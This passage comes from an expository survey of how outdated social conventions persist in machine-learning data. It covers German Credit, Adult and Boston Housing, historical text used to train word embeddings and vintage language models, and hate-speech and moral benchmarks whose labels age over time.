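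One dataset from 2025 shows that researchers still label people by appearance, but not how common the practice is. Its labels are meant to let researchers audit LAION-400M for bias and check whether models pick that bias up. Yang and colleagues prevented this kind of check on ImageNet by keeping their own labels private. The practice is hard to give up because an auditor who wants to know whether a model treats women worse than men needs some record of who appears to be a woman, and for 400 million strangers, researchers can only guess from appearance.

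## Sex, race and household in benchmark tables of personal records

Researchers often use tables of personal records to test whether an algorithm treats groups equally, because a bank, court or census interviewer has usually already recorded each person's sex and race, which annotators of face datasets have to guess. These tables can preserve old conventions in two ways. Their columns contain only what the original record-keepers thought worth asking, in the categories they offered. The outcome a model has to predict may also record what an institution did, even when researchers treat it as a fact about the people in the table.

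Researchers use COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who will commit another crime within two years. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, point out that the table records new arrests rather than new crimes. Where policing is uneven, a model that looks equally accurate for Black and white defendants in the table may not be equally accurate at predicting new crimes.

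### German Credit

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) has distributed it through its repository since 1994. The table has 20 columns about the loan and the borrower, plus one that records the outcome as "good" or "bad". One column combines the borrower's sex and marital status. Another records whether the borrower was a foreign worker. It is named "gastarb", short for *Gastarbeiter* (guest worker), West Germany's word for migrants it expected to stay temporarily.

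The column that combines sex and marital status fits the definition of an outdated norm because it treats the two as a single fact that matters for a loan. The US Congress rejected that idea in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate on either ground. The foreign-worker column is harder to classify, because a lender today may still have a reason to ask about someone's right of residence. The column for whether the borrower has a landline telephone is factually out of date but doesn't reflect an outdated norm.

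Researchers sometimes mistake the outcome for the bank's opinion of an applicant. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), for example, describes the rows as credit applications and the outcome as whether the applicant "is considered creditworthy". According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data, the outcome is whether the borrower kept to the contract. The bank's opinion did affect who is in the table, since everyone in it got a loan, as Fabris and colleagues note. A woman whom the bank refused because of her marital status would not appear, so the table can't show whether the bank treated women fairly. It also can't show how often customers defaulted, because whoever drew the sample deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had.

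The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the data back to older German publications, found serious mistakes in the 1994 documentation, and produced the corrected edition. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) counts eight columns whose categories UCI had mixed up or described wrongly. In the housing column, the documentation labeled tenants as owners, owners as living rent-free, and people living rent-free as tenants. It also reversed the foreign-worker column, so fewer than 5 percent of a German bank's borrowers appeared to be German.

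The most damaging mistake concerns sex. The 1994 documentation assigned each code in the combined column to either men or women, but the bank's code 2 covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced, and the code table has no clear place for widows. Grömping corrected the descriptions, but the bank had already merged these groups in the data, so UCI's page for the corrected edition warns that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the column.

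Many of these mistakes make no difference to a model's accuracy, because a program can learn equally well from code 2 whether it is labelled "tenant" or "owner". They matter when someone tries to explain the model's decisions, and most when someone compares men with women. Suppose women and married men both defaulted on 20 percent of their loans and single men on 40 percent. If code 2 covered equal numbers of women and single men, that group would have a default rate of 30 percent. A researcher who took code 2 to mean "female" would wrongly conclude that women were riskier borrowers than married men.

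Researchers still make this mistake. Fabris and colleagues found it in papers published years after the correction, including *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), which other researchers might consult to avoid such mistakes. *First-See-Then-Design* also uses this column to sort borrowers into men and women. AIF360, a free toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, makes the mistake easy to repeat because its program for loading German Credit offers sex as a protected attribute by default and then drops the original column.

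Some researchers have switched to the corrected data. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* used it and warned that the faulty version had strongly influenced research on credit scoring. But the corrected version is called South German Credit, so anyone looking for "German Credit" will still find the old file. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) presents FairGround, a collection meant to broaden the choice of datasets in fairness research. FairGround includes the corrected version and three versions of the old one.

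### Adult

The Adult dataset has 48,842 rows, each describing a person who took part in a US Census Bureau survey in March 1994. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared it and gave it to UCI in 1996. The task is to predict from 14 columns, including age, sex, race and education, whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The data are in some respects better than most image labels. Fabris and colleagues note that trained, paid interviewers collected them from respondents who consented and described themselves.

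One column in the survey data records each person's role in the household, with values such as "husband", "wife" and "own-child". No American state allowed same-sex couples to marry in 1994, so a husband in the data is a man married to a woman. The Census Bureau's 2020 census form, by contrast, listed same-sex and opposite-sex spouses separately. Developers commonly delete the sex column to keep a model from using it, but the values "husband" and "wife" still contain the same information.

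Adult also puts Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one racial category, which Fabris and colleagues call outdated. Here too, the body that used the old convention later rejected it. The US government split the category in two in 1997.

The 50,000-dollar income threshold in Adult is also a problem, but the dataset makers chose it themselves and no social convention required it. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median income in 1994 was 26,000 dollars. About 24 percent of people earned more than 50,000 dollars, but only 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women did. A program that answered "below" for every woman would therefore be right about 89 percent of the time. This helps explain why a simple model trained on Adult is more accurate for Black people (91.4 percent) and women (92.7 percent) than it is overall (85 percent), although models often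 do worse on disadvantaged groups.

To find out how much the income threshold matters, Ding and colleagues traced the rows back to the original survey and rebuilt the table with exact incomes for 49,531 people. They then moved the threshold in steps from about 6,000 to 70,000 dollars. At each step they trained a model and tried three methods of making it fairer. One changes the data before training, one adds a fairness requirement during training, and one sets a different cut-off for each group afterwards. They first aimed for demographic parity, meaning that the model predicts a high income for the same share of each group.

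Achieving parity reduced accuracy considerably more with the threshold near 25,000 dollars than near 50,000. A researcher who used only the standard table would therefore underestimate how much parity lowers accuracy at more ordinary incomes. The threshold also affected the conflict between different kinds of fairness. With the method that acts during training, raising it steadily worsened equal opportunity, which requires the model to correctly identify the same share of actual high earners in each group. At the highest thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the results were too uncertain to compare methods on this measure. Hundreds of papers had used Adult to develop and compare such methods by 2021, so some of their conclusions may depend on a threshold that Kohavi and Becker could easily have set differently.

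Ding and colleagues built a replacement, Folktables, from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. It has five tasks:

- whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars
- whether someone has public health insurance
- whether someone has moved house in the past year
- whether someone has a job
- whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes

Users can choose any state and any year from 2014 to 2018, and change the income threshold. Setting separate cut-offs for each group reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by closer to 5 percent in others. Over the five years, accuracy fell slightly while the fairness measures stayed almost constant.

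More recent data did not make the models fairer. On the 1994 records, a model recognised 58.0 percent of white high earners and 46.5 percent of Black high earners. On the 2018 records, it recognised 66.5 and 51.7 percent, so the gap widened from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because inflation had reduced the real value of the 50,000-dollar threshold for high earners by 2018. Ding and colleagues attribute the lasting gap mainly to social inequality, which the surveys record. A newer table can replace old categories, but it will still reflect the inequality that exists at the time of the survey.

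Folktables covers only the United States, a limitation that Ding and colleagues acknowledge. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues looked for European data that could replace Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

### Boston Housing

Each of the 506 rows in the Boston Housing dataset describes a census tract, a small area used for counting population, rather than a person. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, a guide from a project that makes fairness software, explains its origin. In 1978 the economists Harrison and Rubinfeld wanted to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air. To isolate the effect of pollution on house prices, they had to account for other influences, and they represented race with this formula:

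B = 1000(Bk − 0.63)²

Bk is the Black share of residents in the town. The formula measures how far that share is from 63 percent and squares the difference, so it gives the same result for equal distances above and below:

| Black share (Bk) | Bk − 0.63 | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 | 396.9 |
| 0.26 | −0.37 | 136.9 |
| 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 136.9 |

A town that is 26 percent Black gets the same B value, 136.9, as one that is entirely Black. Only values of 136.9 or less are ambiguous in this way. A value of 396.9 always means the town had no Black residents.

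The formula reflects an assumption about segregation that Harrison and Rubinfeld set out in the definition Fairlearn reprints. They expected house prices to fall as the Black share of the population rose from a low level, if white people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours, and to rise again at very high shares because of discrimination in the housing market. scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, a notice from the makers of a popular machine learning library, summarises this as an assumption that "racial self-segregation" raises prices. That summary is loose, because the definition refers to white prejudice and market discrimination, not to Black residents choosing to live apart.

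Fairlearn's objections to the formula are stronger. Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no basis for the figure of 63 percent, and Fairlearn cites other research that found no support for the idea that segregation raises prices. The guide also criticises the column that gives the percentage of residents of "lower status". This percentage is the average of the share of adults without some high school education and the share of male workers classed as labourers, so women's jobs don't affect it. If 20 percent of a tract's adults lacked that education and 10 percent of its male workers were labourers, 15 percent of its residents would be recorded as lower status.

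Harrison and Rubinfeld included the column to account for prejudice, a legitimate aim in a study of house prices. It became a bigger problem when machine learning researchers adopted the table as a general test of prediction, because a model's score then depended partly on how well it reproduced the effects of racial discrimination on prices in 1970s Boston. Deleting the column only partly solves the problem because, as Fairlearn warns, other columns are related to race and can stand in for it.

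### The dispute over removing Boston Housing

For years scikit-learn supplied Boston Housing as a practice dataset for beginners. In July 2017 a user named G. Reina called the dataset's race column "incredibly racist" and asked scikit-learn's developers to replace the dataset with newer data on house sales in Ames, Iowa. Several people defended the dataset in the discussion that followed.

One of their arguments was that removing the table would break the many tutorials that used it. Gaël Varoquaux, a scikit-learn developer, added that printed books still used the Lena image and that the image that replaced it in another library was less useful for showing how to remove noise. Nunez-Iglesias (2017), in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, replied that tutorials teach general principles and can do so with other data. He had helped to remove Lena from scikit-image, a related library,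 and thought the disruption caused by a change should count for little in an ethical question.

The other arguments were about what people can learn from such data. Sean Violante pointed out that white families might have left central Boston to avoid pollution or to avoid Black neighbours, and that nobody can tell these motives apart without data on race. A contributor quoted in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset* argued that developers need records of ethnicity to check whether automatic decisions repeat past human bias. Varoquaux feared that dropping such data would hide social problems instead of solving them. He gave the example of an IQ dataset from his teaching, in which a difference between men and women disappears once students take education into account.

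These are good reasons to record race in some datasets, but they don't justify this column. A student who wants to study segregation needs the Black share itself, and the formula makes that share ambiguous for the towns with the most Black residents. Varoquaux's defence also assumes that teachers discuss what the data contain. Nunez-Iglesias pointed out that none of the library's tutorials mentioned the race column, and that its official description treated the column as a natural thing to measure. He asked how a Black student would feel on reading it.

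Varoquaux answered in 2017 that the data would stay. The library's developers gradually reversed this decision after users raised the matter again in 2020. By that October, volunteers had removed the table from scikit-learn's examples and tests, and Olivier Grisel, another developer, asked what to do with the function that loaded it. He leaned towards keeping it with an explanation of the ethical problem. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, liked the idea but wanted users to see a warning whenever they loaded the data. The developers eventually marked the function as obsolete in version 1.0 and removed it in version 1.2. In their notice, they still explained how to get the table from its original source for anyone who wanted to study or teach ethical problems in data science.

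Fairlearn kept a copy for the same purpose, with a warning that appears by default. Guo (2025) uses the table this way in *Boston Housing and fairness assessment* and asks students what they can learn from the misuse of sensitive columns. The teaching defence works for a lesson like this one, where the discrimination is the subject. It is much weaker for an ordinary exercise in fitting a line to house prices, because the Ames data would work just as well.

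### Use in recent research

These tables also appear in research, as teaching materials tend to do. LaCroix and Luccioni note that the Titanic exercise spread from tutorials and blog posts into published studies. Fairlearn lists research papers that used Boston Housing to test new methods. Adult and German Credit are more firmly established, and fairness researchers regularly publish results based on them.

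Two surveys have counted how often researchers use these datasets. Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 (21 percent), COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35 (6 percent). Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies from software engineering and last updated their search in September 2025. Of these studies, 48 used Adult (51 percent) and 37 used German Credit (39 percent). The higher percentages don't show that use has grown, since the second survey covers a different field and includes older papers. There seems to be no count for 2025 and 2026 alone. There also seems to be no recent count for Boston Housing, which was not among the nine datasets that Fabris and colleagues found in ten or more articles.

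Researchers still use the two older tables. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) and *FairRF* (2026) both use Adult and German Credit. The first treats credit history as a relatively fair basis for judging the German borrowers, although a person whom banks had always refused would have had no chance to build one. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses tasks built from Adult, a table from 1994, to evaluate language models. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (November 2026) also uses Adult. Its checklist entry on existing data covers credit to the dataset's makers, the version and the licence, but the guidelines for that entry don't require any discussion of the data's age or categories.

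Other researchers have switched datasets or can explain why they haven't. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) observes that most studies test methods on one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit. It uses eight evaluations and replaces Adult with Folktables. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) keeps German Credit for a different task, checking whether the record behind an automatic decision matches how people describe themselves. It acknowledges that the loans date from the 1970s and that bad loans are overrepresented in the sample, but considers both faults less serious for this purpose than for deciding who should get credit. This defence is reasonable as long as nobody uses the table to compare men with women.

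## Attitudes in old books and newspapers used as training text

Unlike the image collections and tables described so far, old books and newspapers have no labels or columns for a curator to read. A language model trained on them learns their writers' attitudes from the way words occur together, even where no sentence states those attitudes. Models trained only on old text reproduce some of the views of their period. Most language models, however, are trained on a little old text and a great deal of recent text, and researchers know much less about how the old text affects them.

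### From word use to association

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings lie close together. A program calculates each word's numbers from the words that appear near it in ordinary text, so words with similar neighbours get similar numbers.

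A version with two numbers per word is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose someone counts how often four words occur near "kitchen" and near "office" in an old newspaper:

| Word | Times near "kitchen" | Times near "office" |
|---|---|---|
| man | 28 | 96 |
| woman | 80 | 60 |
| charming | 96 | 28 |
| logical | 0 | 100 |

Dividing the counts by 100 turns each row into a point at distance 1 from the origin, such as (0.28, 0.96) for "man". One common measure of association, the relative norm distance, then compares how far a list of words lies from each of two groups:

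Score = Σ ( ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖ )

Here w is the point for a word on the list, m is the average point for words that refer to men, f is the average point for words that refer to women, and ‖ ‖ means distance. A positive score means the listed words lie closer to the words that refer to women.

"Charming" is 0.96 from "man" and 0.36 from "woman", and subtracting the second distance from the first gives a score of 0.60. "Logical" is 0.28 from "man" and 0.89 from "woman", so its score is −0.61. The scores show, without counting sentences that call women charming, that the newspaper's text associates charm with women and logic with men. The two scores add up to almost zero, so a list of words can have a total near zero and still contain strong stereotypes that point in opposite directions.

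Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used a related measure, the Word Embedding Association Test. It compares two sets of words, such as words for men and for women, with two sets of attributes, such as career and family words:

d = (mean of s over the first set − mean of s over the second set) / (standard deviation of s over both sets)

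For each word, s is its average similarity to the first set of attributes minus its average similarity to the second. Using embeddings made from web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had already found in people. They concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias, so the size of d needs some caution. Researchers also can't tell from web text how old an attitude is, since people still write stereotyped sentences today, so they need text with dates.

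### A century of American text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used nine sets of embeddings, each made from books and other writing from a single decade of the twentieth century. They measured how close the names of occupations were to words for men and women, and compared these scores with the share of women in each occupation in the US census. The scores were related to the census figures in much the same way in every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. For example, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation that was about 12 percent women in any decade.

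This alone doesn't show that embeddings contain attitudes, because "nurse" may lie close to "woman" simply because most nurses were women. Garg and colleagues checked this with a modern embedding made from news articles, using online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. When they used both the ratings and the census shares to predict the embedding's scores, only the ratings made a significant difference. The embedding matched stereotypes about jobs more closely than it matched the actual workforce. They could not repeat this check for 1910, because nobody had collected such ratings then.

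In two older surveys, from 1977 and 1990, people had rated how strongly each adjective suggested men or women. Their ratings correlated with the scores from the text of the same decade. The adjectives most closely associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in the 1910 text, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in the 1990 text. Words for intelligence became more associated with women over the century, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. Adjective associations as a whole changed most abruptly between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement.

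Garg and colleagues found a similar change for Asian surnames. Before 1950 the adjectives closest to these surnames were often harsh words for outsiders, and by 1990 they included "passive" and "inhibited", which belong to a different stereotype. The researchers could not study Black Americans this way because they identified ethnic groups by surname, and Black and white Americans share too many surnames.

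Garg and colleagues acknowledge that printed text may not match what most people thought at the time. This is a serious limitation for historians of public opinion, but it matters less for people choosing training data, because a model learns from what was printed, regardless of what readers believed.

### Models trained only on old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text published before a chosen date. Historians want such models because a modern model's training text also covers what happened after that date. Like the programs that make embeddings, a language model learns from which words occur together, but it can also write whole sentences, which may express an attitude explicitly.

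In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on about 136,000 documents from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones in the text by almost five to one. When they mapped 50 words connected with civilisation and empire, "progress" fell near "empire", "conquest" and "dominion". In a modern model it fell near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The contrast is plausible, but the mapping method flattens many dimensions into a picture and can distort distances. They also give no figure for how strong the difference is.

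The larger vintage models provide less evidence about attitudes than their size might suggest. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained it on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. They warn that it may write things people now find offensive, but they tested its general ability and knowledge of historical events, not its opinions.

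Ranke-4B is a family of models from the University of Zurich, each with about four billion parameters and a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, says that models of this kind reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of a period more reliably than a modern model told to imitate it. The claim is unsurprising, since reproducing those judgements is the project's purpose, but the essay contains no measurements to support it.

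In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930 as the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web text. Comparing the opinions of the two would be a very direct test of how old text affects a model. Levine and colleagues compared them on language, arithmetic and general knowledge, but report no comparison of attitudes. They do warn users that Talkie reflects the values of its sources and can be offensive.

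Even vintage models are seldom trained only on old text. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany because later documents got past the filter. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a worse case in Classical Chinese. Liu's first collection was supposed to end in 1840, but hardly any of it dated from after 1644, apart from some stray twentieth-century material. The program that dated the books had mistaken the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the name of a sixth-century dynasty.

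Post-training can add modern attitudes too. To turn Talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues had a current AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to 1930. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". The versions without post-training are therefore better evidence of what a model learns from old text.

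Models trained on old text are not a record of what people in general thought in 1875 or 1913. *Chronologic* (2026) points out that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour, and that compressing them into a model may smooth out the differences between groups. TimeCapsule was trained largely on parliamentary papers, so it learned little from people whom those papers mentioned only as a problem to discuss.

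### A test for prejudice in a Polish model

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, tried to measure how often a vintage model writes something prejudiced when nobody has raised the subject. The model is small, with 349 million parameters, and was trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly in newspapers and magazines. Four fifths of the text came from one library in Kraków.

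Kocur prompted the model with documents kept out of its training data, choosing only those that named no national, ethnic or religious group. Using a word list, Kocur found that 320 of the model's 2,577 continuations (12.4 percent) did name a group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order, with the list's most charged terms left unmarked, and judged 3 to be prejudiced under a written definition.

If those 32 are typical, about 1.2 percent of all the continuations were prejudiced. With so few readings, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 percent. The word list covered only national, ethnic and religious groups, so the count also leaves out contempt for women, which Kocur says is common in Polish print of the period. Kocur gives no matching figure for a modern Polish model, so the result can't show how much of the prejudice comes from the age of the text.

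Using AI models as judges would have been quicker but much less reliable. Kocur gave five current language models the written definition and 301 continuations selected with an earlier version of the word list. One model classified 6.3 percent of the continuations as prejudiced and another 39.9 percent, so the rate reported by a study with a single judge would have depended heavily on which model it used.

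Kocur also published a sample that began from a loaded prompt, a phrase from period debates about Jews in Galicia, then a province of Austria-Hungary. A smaller version of the model continued it with a stock antisemitic stereotype. The 349-million-parameter version wrote in the style of a population study, with invented figures that contradicted each other. The sample shows that a user can get the models to produce this material, but it should be kept apart from these rates because one text from each model isn't enough to estimate how often the material would appear unprompted.

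### Out-of-copyright collections and their filtering

Developers of general-purpose models also use old text, partly for legal reasons. A book can stay in copyright in the United States for 95 years after publication. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as their cutoff because works published up to then were in the public domain in 2026. A developer who wants books without paying for licences or risking a lawsuit will therefore find mostly books that are at least 95 years old. The copyright boundary moves forward a year every January, so the newest free books stay about the same age.

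Institutional Books, a 242-billion-token collection of books scanned from Harvard Library, is a major source of old text. It supplied 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, but developers with no interest in history can use it too. Common Corpus, an open collection intended for training general models, also includes many old books and newspapers. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, ordinary chatbots have learned from Victorian advertisements and medieval poetry as well as from Reddit.

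*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett et al., 2024) describes a filter that the makers of Common Corpus built for harmful historical text. The paper argues that existing filters, designed for web pages, work poorly on old documents because these differ in style and contain many scanning errors. The team assembled a set of texts rated for violence and for four kinds of discrimination, based on race or origin, sex, religion and disability. They then trained a small classifier, Celadon, to give similar ratings across a very large collection with little computation. They aimed to reduce harmful output while keeping as much text as possible for training.

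Scanning errors are an obstacle to this. When Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand, 9 were beyond repair, often because the scanning software had mixed up lines from neighbouring columns. A classifier given such a passage may miss an insult or detect one that was not in the original text.

A filter of this kind also works on one passage at a time, so it catches open hostility better than the associations that Garg and colleagues measured. A 1910 story that calls its heroine "placid" contains nothing to remove, but thousands of such stories can still teach a model that women are placid. A developer could prevent that only by changing the balance of the whole collection.

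Historians may not want any filter. Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately left the prejudice in TimeCapsule's text. They argue that a Victorian model without it would be useless for studying how racism and empire worked, but accept that products for the general public need safety training. Kocur similarly released the Polish models for research but advises against putting them online for the public without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are.

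### Old text as a small share of the training data

A model trained entirely on old text is weak evidence about a model for which old text is only a small part of the training data. If a developer added all of Institutional Books to a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the collection would make up about 2.4 percent of the total. The rest would contain many modern statements on the same subjects, including criticism of the old views.

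There is little direct evidence on mixtures of old and modern text. Luo and colleagues say they did not systematically study the proportions of their sources, all of which were old. Comparing a mainstream model's answers with opinion surveys can show whether it sounds dated, but not which part of its training text is responsible.

Some indirect evidence suggests that recent text usually influences models more than older text does. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) reports that models trained mainly on text from recent decades project modern ideas onto the past, and that telling them to adopt a historical point of view only partly helps. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) argues, in Liu's summary, that even further training on period text does not remove the problem. A modern model that struggles to sound Victorian on request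 seems unlikely to do so often by accident.

Kocur's spelling measurements come closest to an experiment on mixed conventions. Polish printers before 1918 used two spellings for a common word ending, an older "-cya" and a newer "-cja". The newer form made up about 28 percent of cases in the training text. After neutral prompts, the model used it in about 27 percent of cases (plus or minus roughly 15 points), so it seems to have reproduced the two conventions in the same proportion as its training text. When Kocur began the prompt with four passages written entirely in the older spelling, the model's use of the newer one fell to 3 percent.

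Two modern Polish models used the newer spelling at least 95 percent of the time, and a heading that presented the text as a 1905 newspaper hardly changed this. But with the same four passages, their rates fell to 45 and 77 percent.

If models reproduce old attitudes the way they reproduce old spellings, a small share of old text in the training data would rarely affect answers to ordinary questions. The attitudes would appear more often when someone pastes in an old letter or asks for a story in the style of 1900. This is only a guess, because a spelling is far simpler than an attitude and none of these models had been through the post-training that shapes a chatbot's opinions.

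Researchers could test the guess directly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* suggests training models with and without a particular group of writers, such as the "New Woman" novelists of the late nineteenth century, and measuring how the opinions about marriage in the models' output change. A developer could apply the same design to a general training set by training two otherwise identical models, one with the out-of-copyright books and one with the same amount of recent text in their place, and asking both the same questions.

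## Past judgements used as correct answers

Some benchmarks test social judgements, such as whether a comment is offensive or an act is wrong, and use the views of a few annotators as the correct answers. A system can then lose marks for meeting today's standard, as with the website comments labelled in 2012.

LaCroix and Luccioni object to moral benchmarks on more general grounds. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose who should die when a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash. A benchmark made from the players' choices would measure how closely a system matches their average opinion, but what people say they would do does not settle what anyone ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark with correct moral answers would need moral facts that researchers can discover, and philosophers disagree about whether any exist. Moral realists, who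 believe that moral facts exist, can reject this second argument but would still have to accept that the labels record opinions.

### Words that gain or lose an offensive sense

A word can become an insult while keeping its ordinary meaning. "Snowflake" still refers to snow, but it is now also a taunt for people seen as oversensitive. An annotator who marked "what a snowflake" as harmless may have been right at the time. A slur can also stop being an insult when its targets use it for themselves, and a filter trained on old labels then blocks the people it was meant to protect.

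Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, tried to build a list of English words that have changed in this way. They compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, many of them from extremist forums, and narrowed down their candidates in steps:

| Step | Terms left |
|---|---|
| Combine nine existing lists of abusive words | 21,263 |
| Keep singular forms of at least four letters with a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
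| Require an offensive and a neutral sense, and at least four uses in each period | 2,503 |
| Have a small language model check the definitions | 522 |
| Have two larger models judge each word by past and present standards | 23 |
| Check the remaining words by hand | 19 |

The team decided against letting a language model judge the whole list, partly because running open models over thousands of words would have taken too long. Models also tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive, because they learn mostly from recent text and their post-training follows current moderation policies. For the first model check, the team therefore hid each word and showed only its definitions, without dates.

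The second check depended more on the models' idea of the past. Two Gemini 3 models judged the 522 words once as an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one, and the team looked for words that got different verdicts. The results were very unstable. On average, two runs of the same model shared only about 20 percent of the words they found, and runs of different models shared about 5 percent. The team ran each model ten times and kept the words that both models had found at least once. These included all five control words the team had chosen in advance, but this was an easy test because the five were well-known examples such as "karen" and "snowflake".

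All 19 words moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because newspaper editors rarely printed insults and no large collection of labelled hate speech exists for earlier centuries. The same problem affects individual words such as "swine", which is on the list although English speakers were using it as an insult long before 1770. The list is useful for testing whether a filter can distinguish a word's two senses, but it can't show how often words change meaning or in which direction they usually change.

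### Fixed benchmarks and newer language

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that do well on fixed hate speech benchmarks also cope with changes in language. It compares 20 language models' results on two tests of such changes with their scores on four established benchmarks.

The first test used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore. For each year, the researchers calculated an F1 score:

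F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For hateful posts, P is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and R is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. GPT-4o, the best model overall, had its score fall from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and most other models declined too. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older meanings of words, for example reading "gammon" as ham when it is a political insult.

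Judging from their published scores, much of the decline may have a simpler cause. Hateful posts seem to have become rarer in the sample, which lowers F1 because false alarms then make up more of what a model flags. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, and its scores on the other posts match those of a program that always answers "respectful". If it did always give that answer, hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 29 percent in 2022. That change alone would lower the F1 of a model that always caught 80 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest from 0.76 to 0.63, which is enough to account for most of GPT-4o's decline. The test also can't show whether annotators' standards changed, because the dates are those of the posts, not the labels.

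The second test avoids the problem of the changing mix. It consists of 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaces one expression with a newer one of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". A model should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4 percent. Google's Perspective API, a tool built to score toxic comments, changed its answer on only 2.9 percent and was also the most accurate.

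The researchers then compared how the models ranked on each fixed benchmark and on each test of change. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other:

| Fixed benchmark | Posts by year | New expressions |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

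Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks are unreliable predictors over time. But with only 20 models, the 90 percent confidence intervals for all of these correlations include zero, so the slightly negative figures may be due to chance. The intervals still make a strong positive relation unlikely, since seven of the eight have an upper limit below 0.32. The fixed benchmarks correlated somewhat better with each other, averaging 0.36, though a single correlation of that size among 20 models would also be hard to distinguish from zero. A high score on a fixed benchmark was therefore a poor guide to how well these models handled newer language. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

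### Moral verdicts from 2020

Two large collections of moral judgements from 2020 are still in use. They deal with disagreement in nearly opposite ways.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Most came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in the spring of 2020, and the annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. For the short examples of everyday morality, a worker used their own judgement to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. For well-being, workers instead ranked scenarios by how pleasant they thought a typical American would find them.

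Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they removed disagreement at several points:

- They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.
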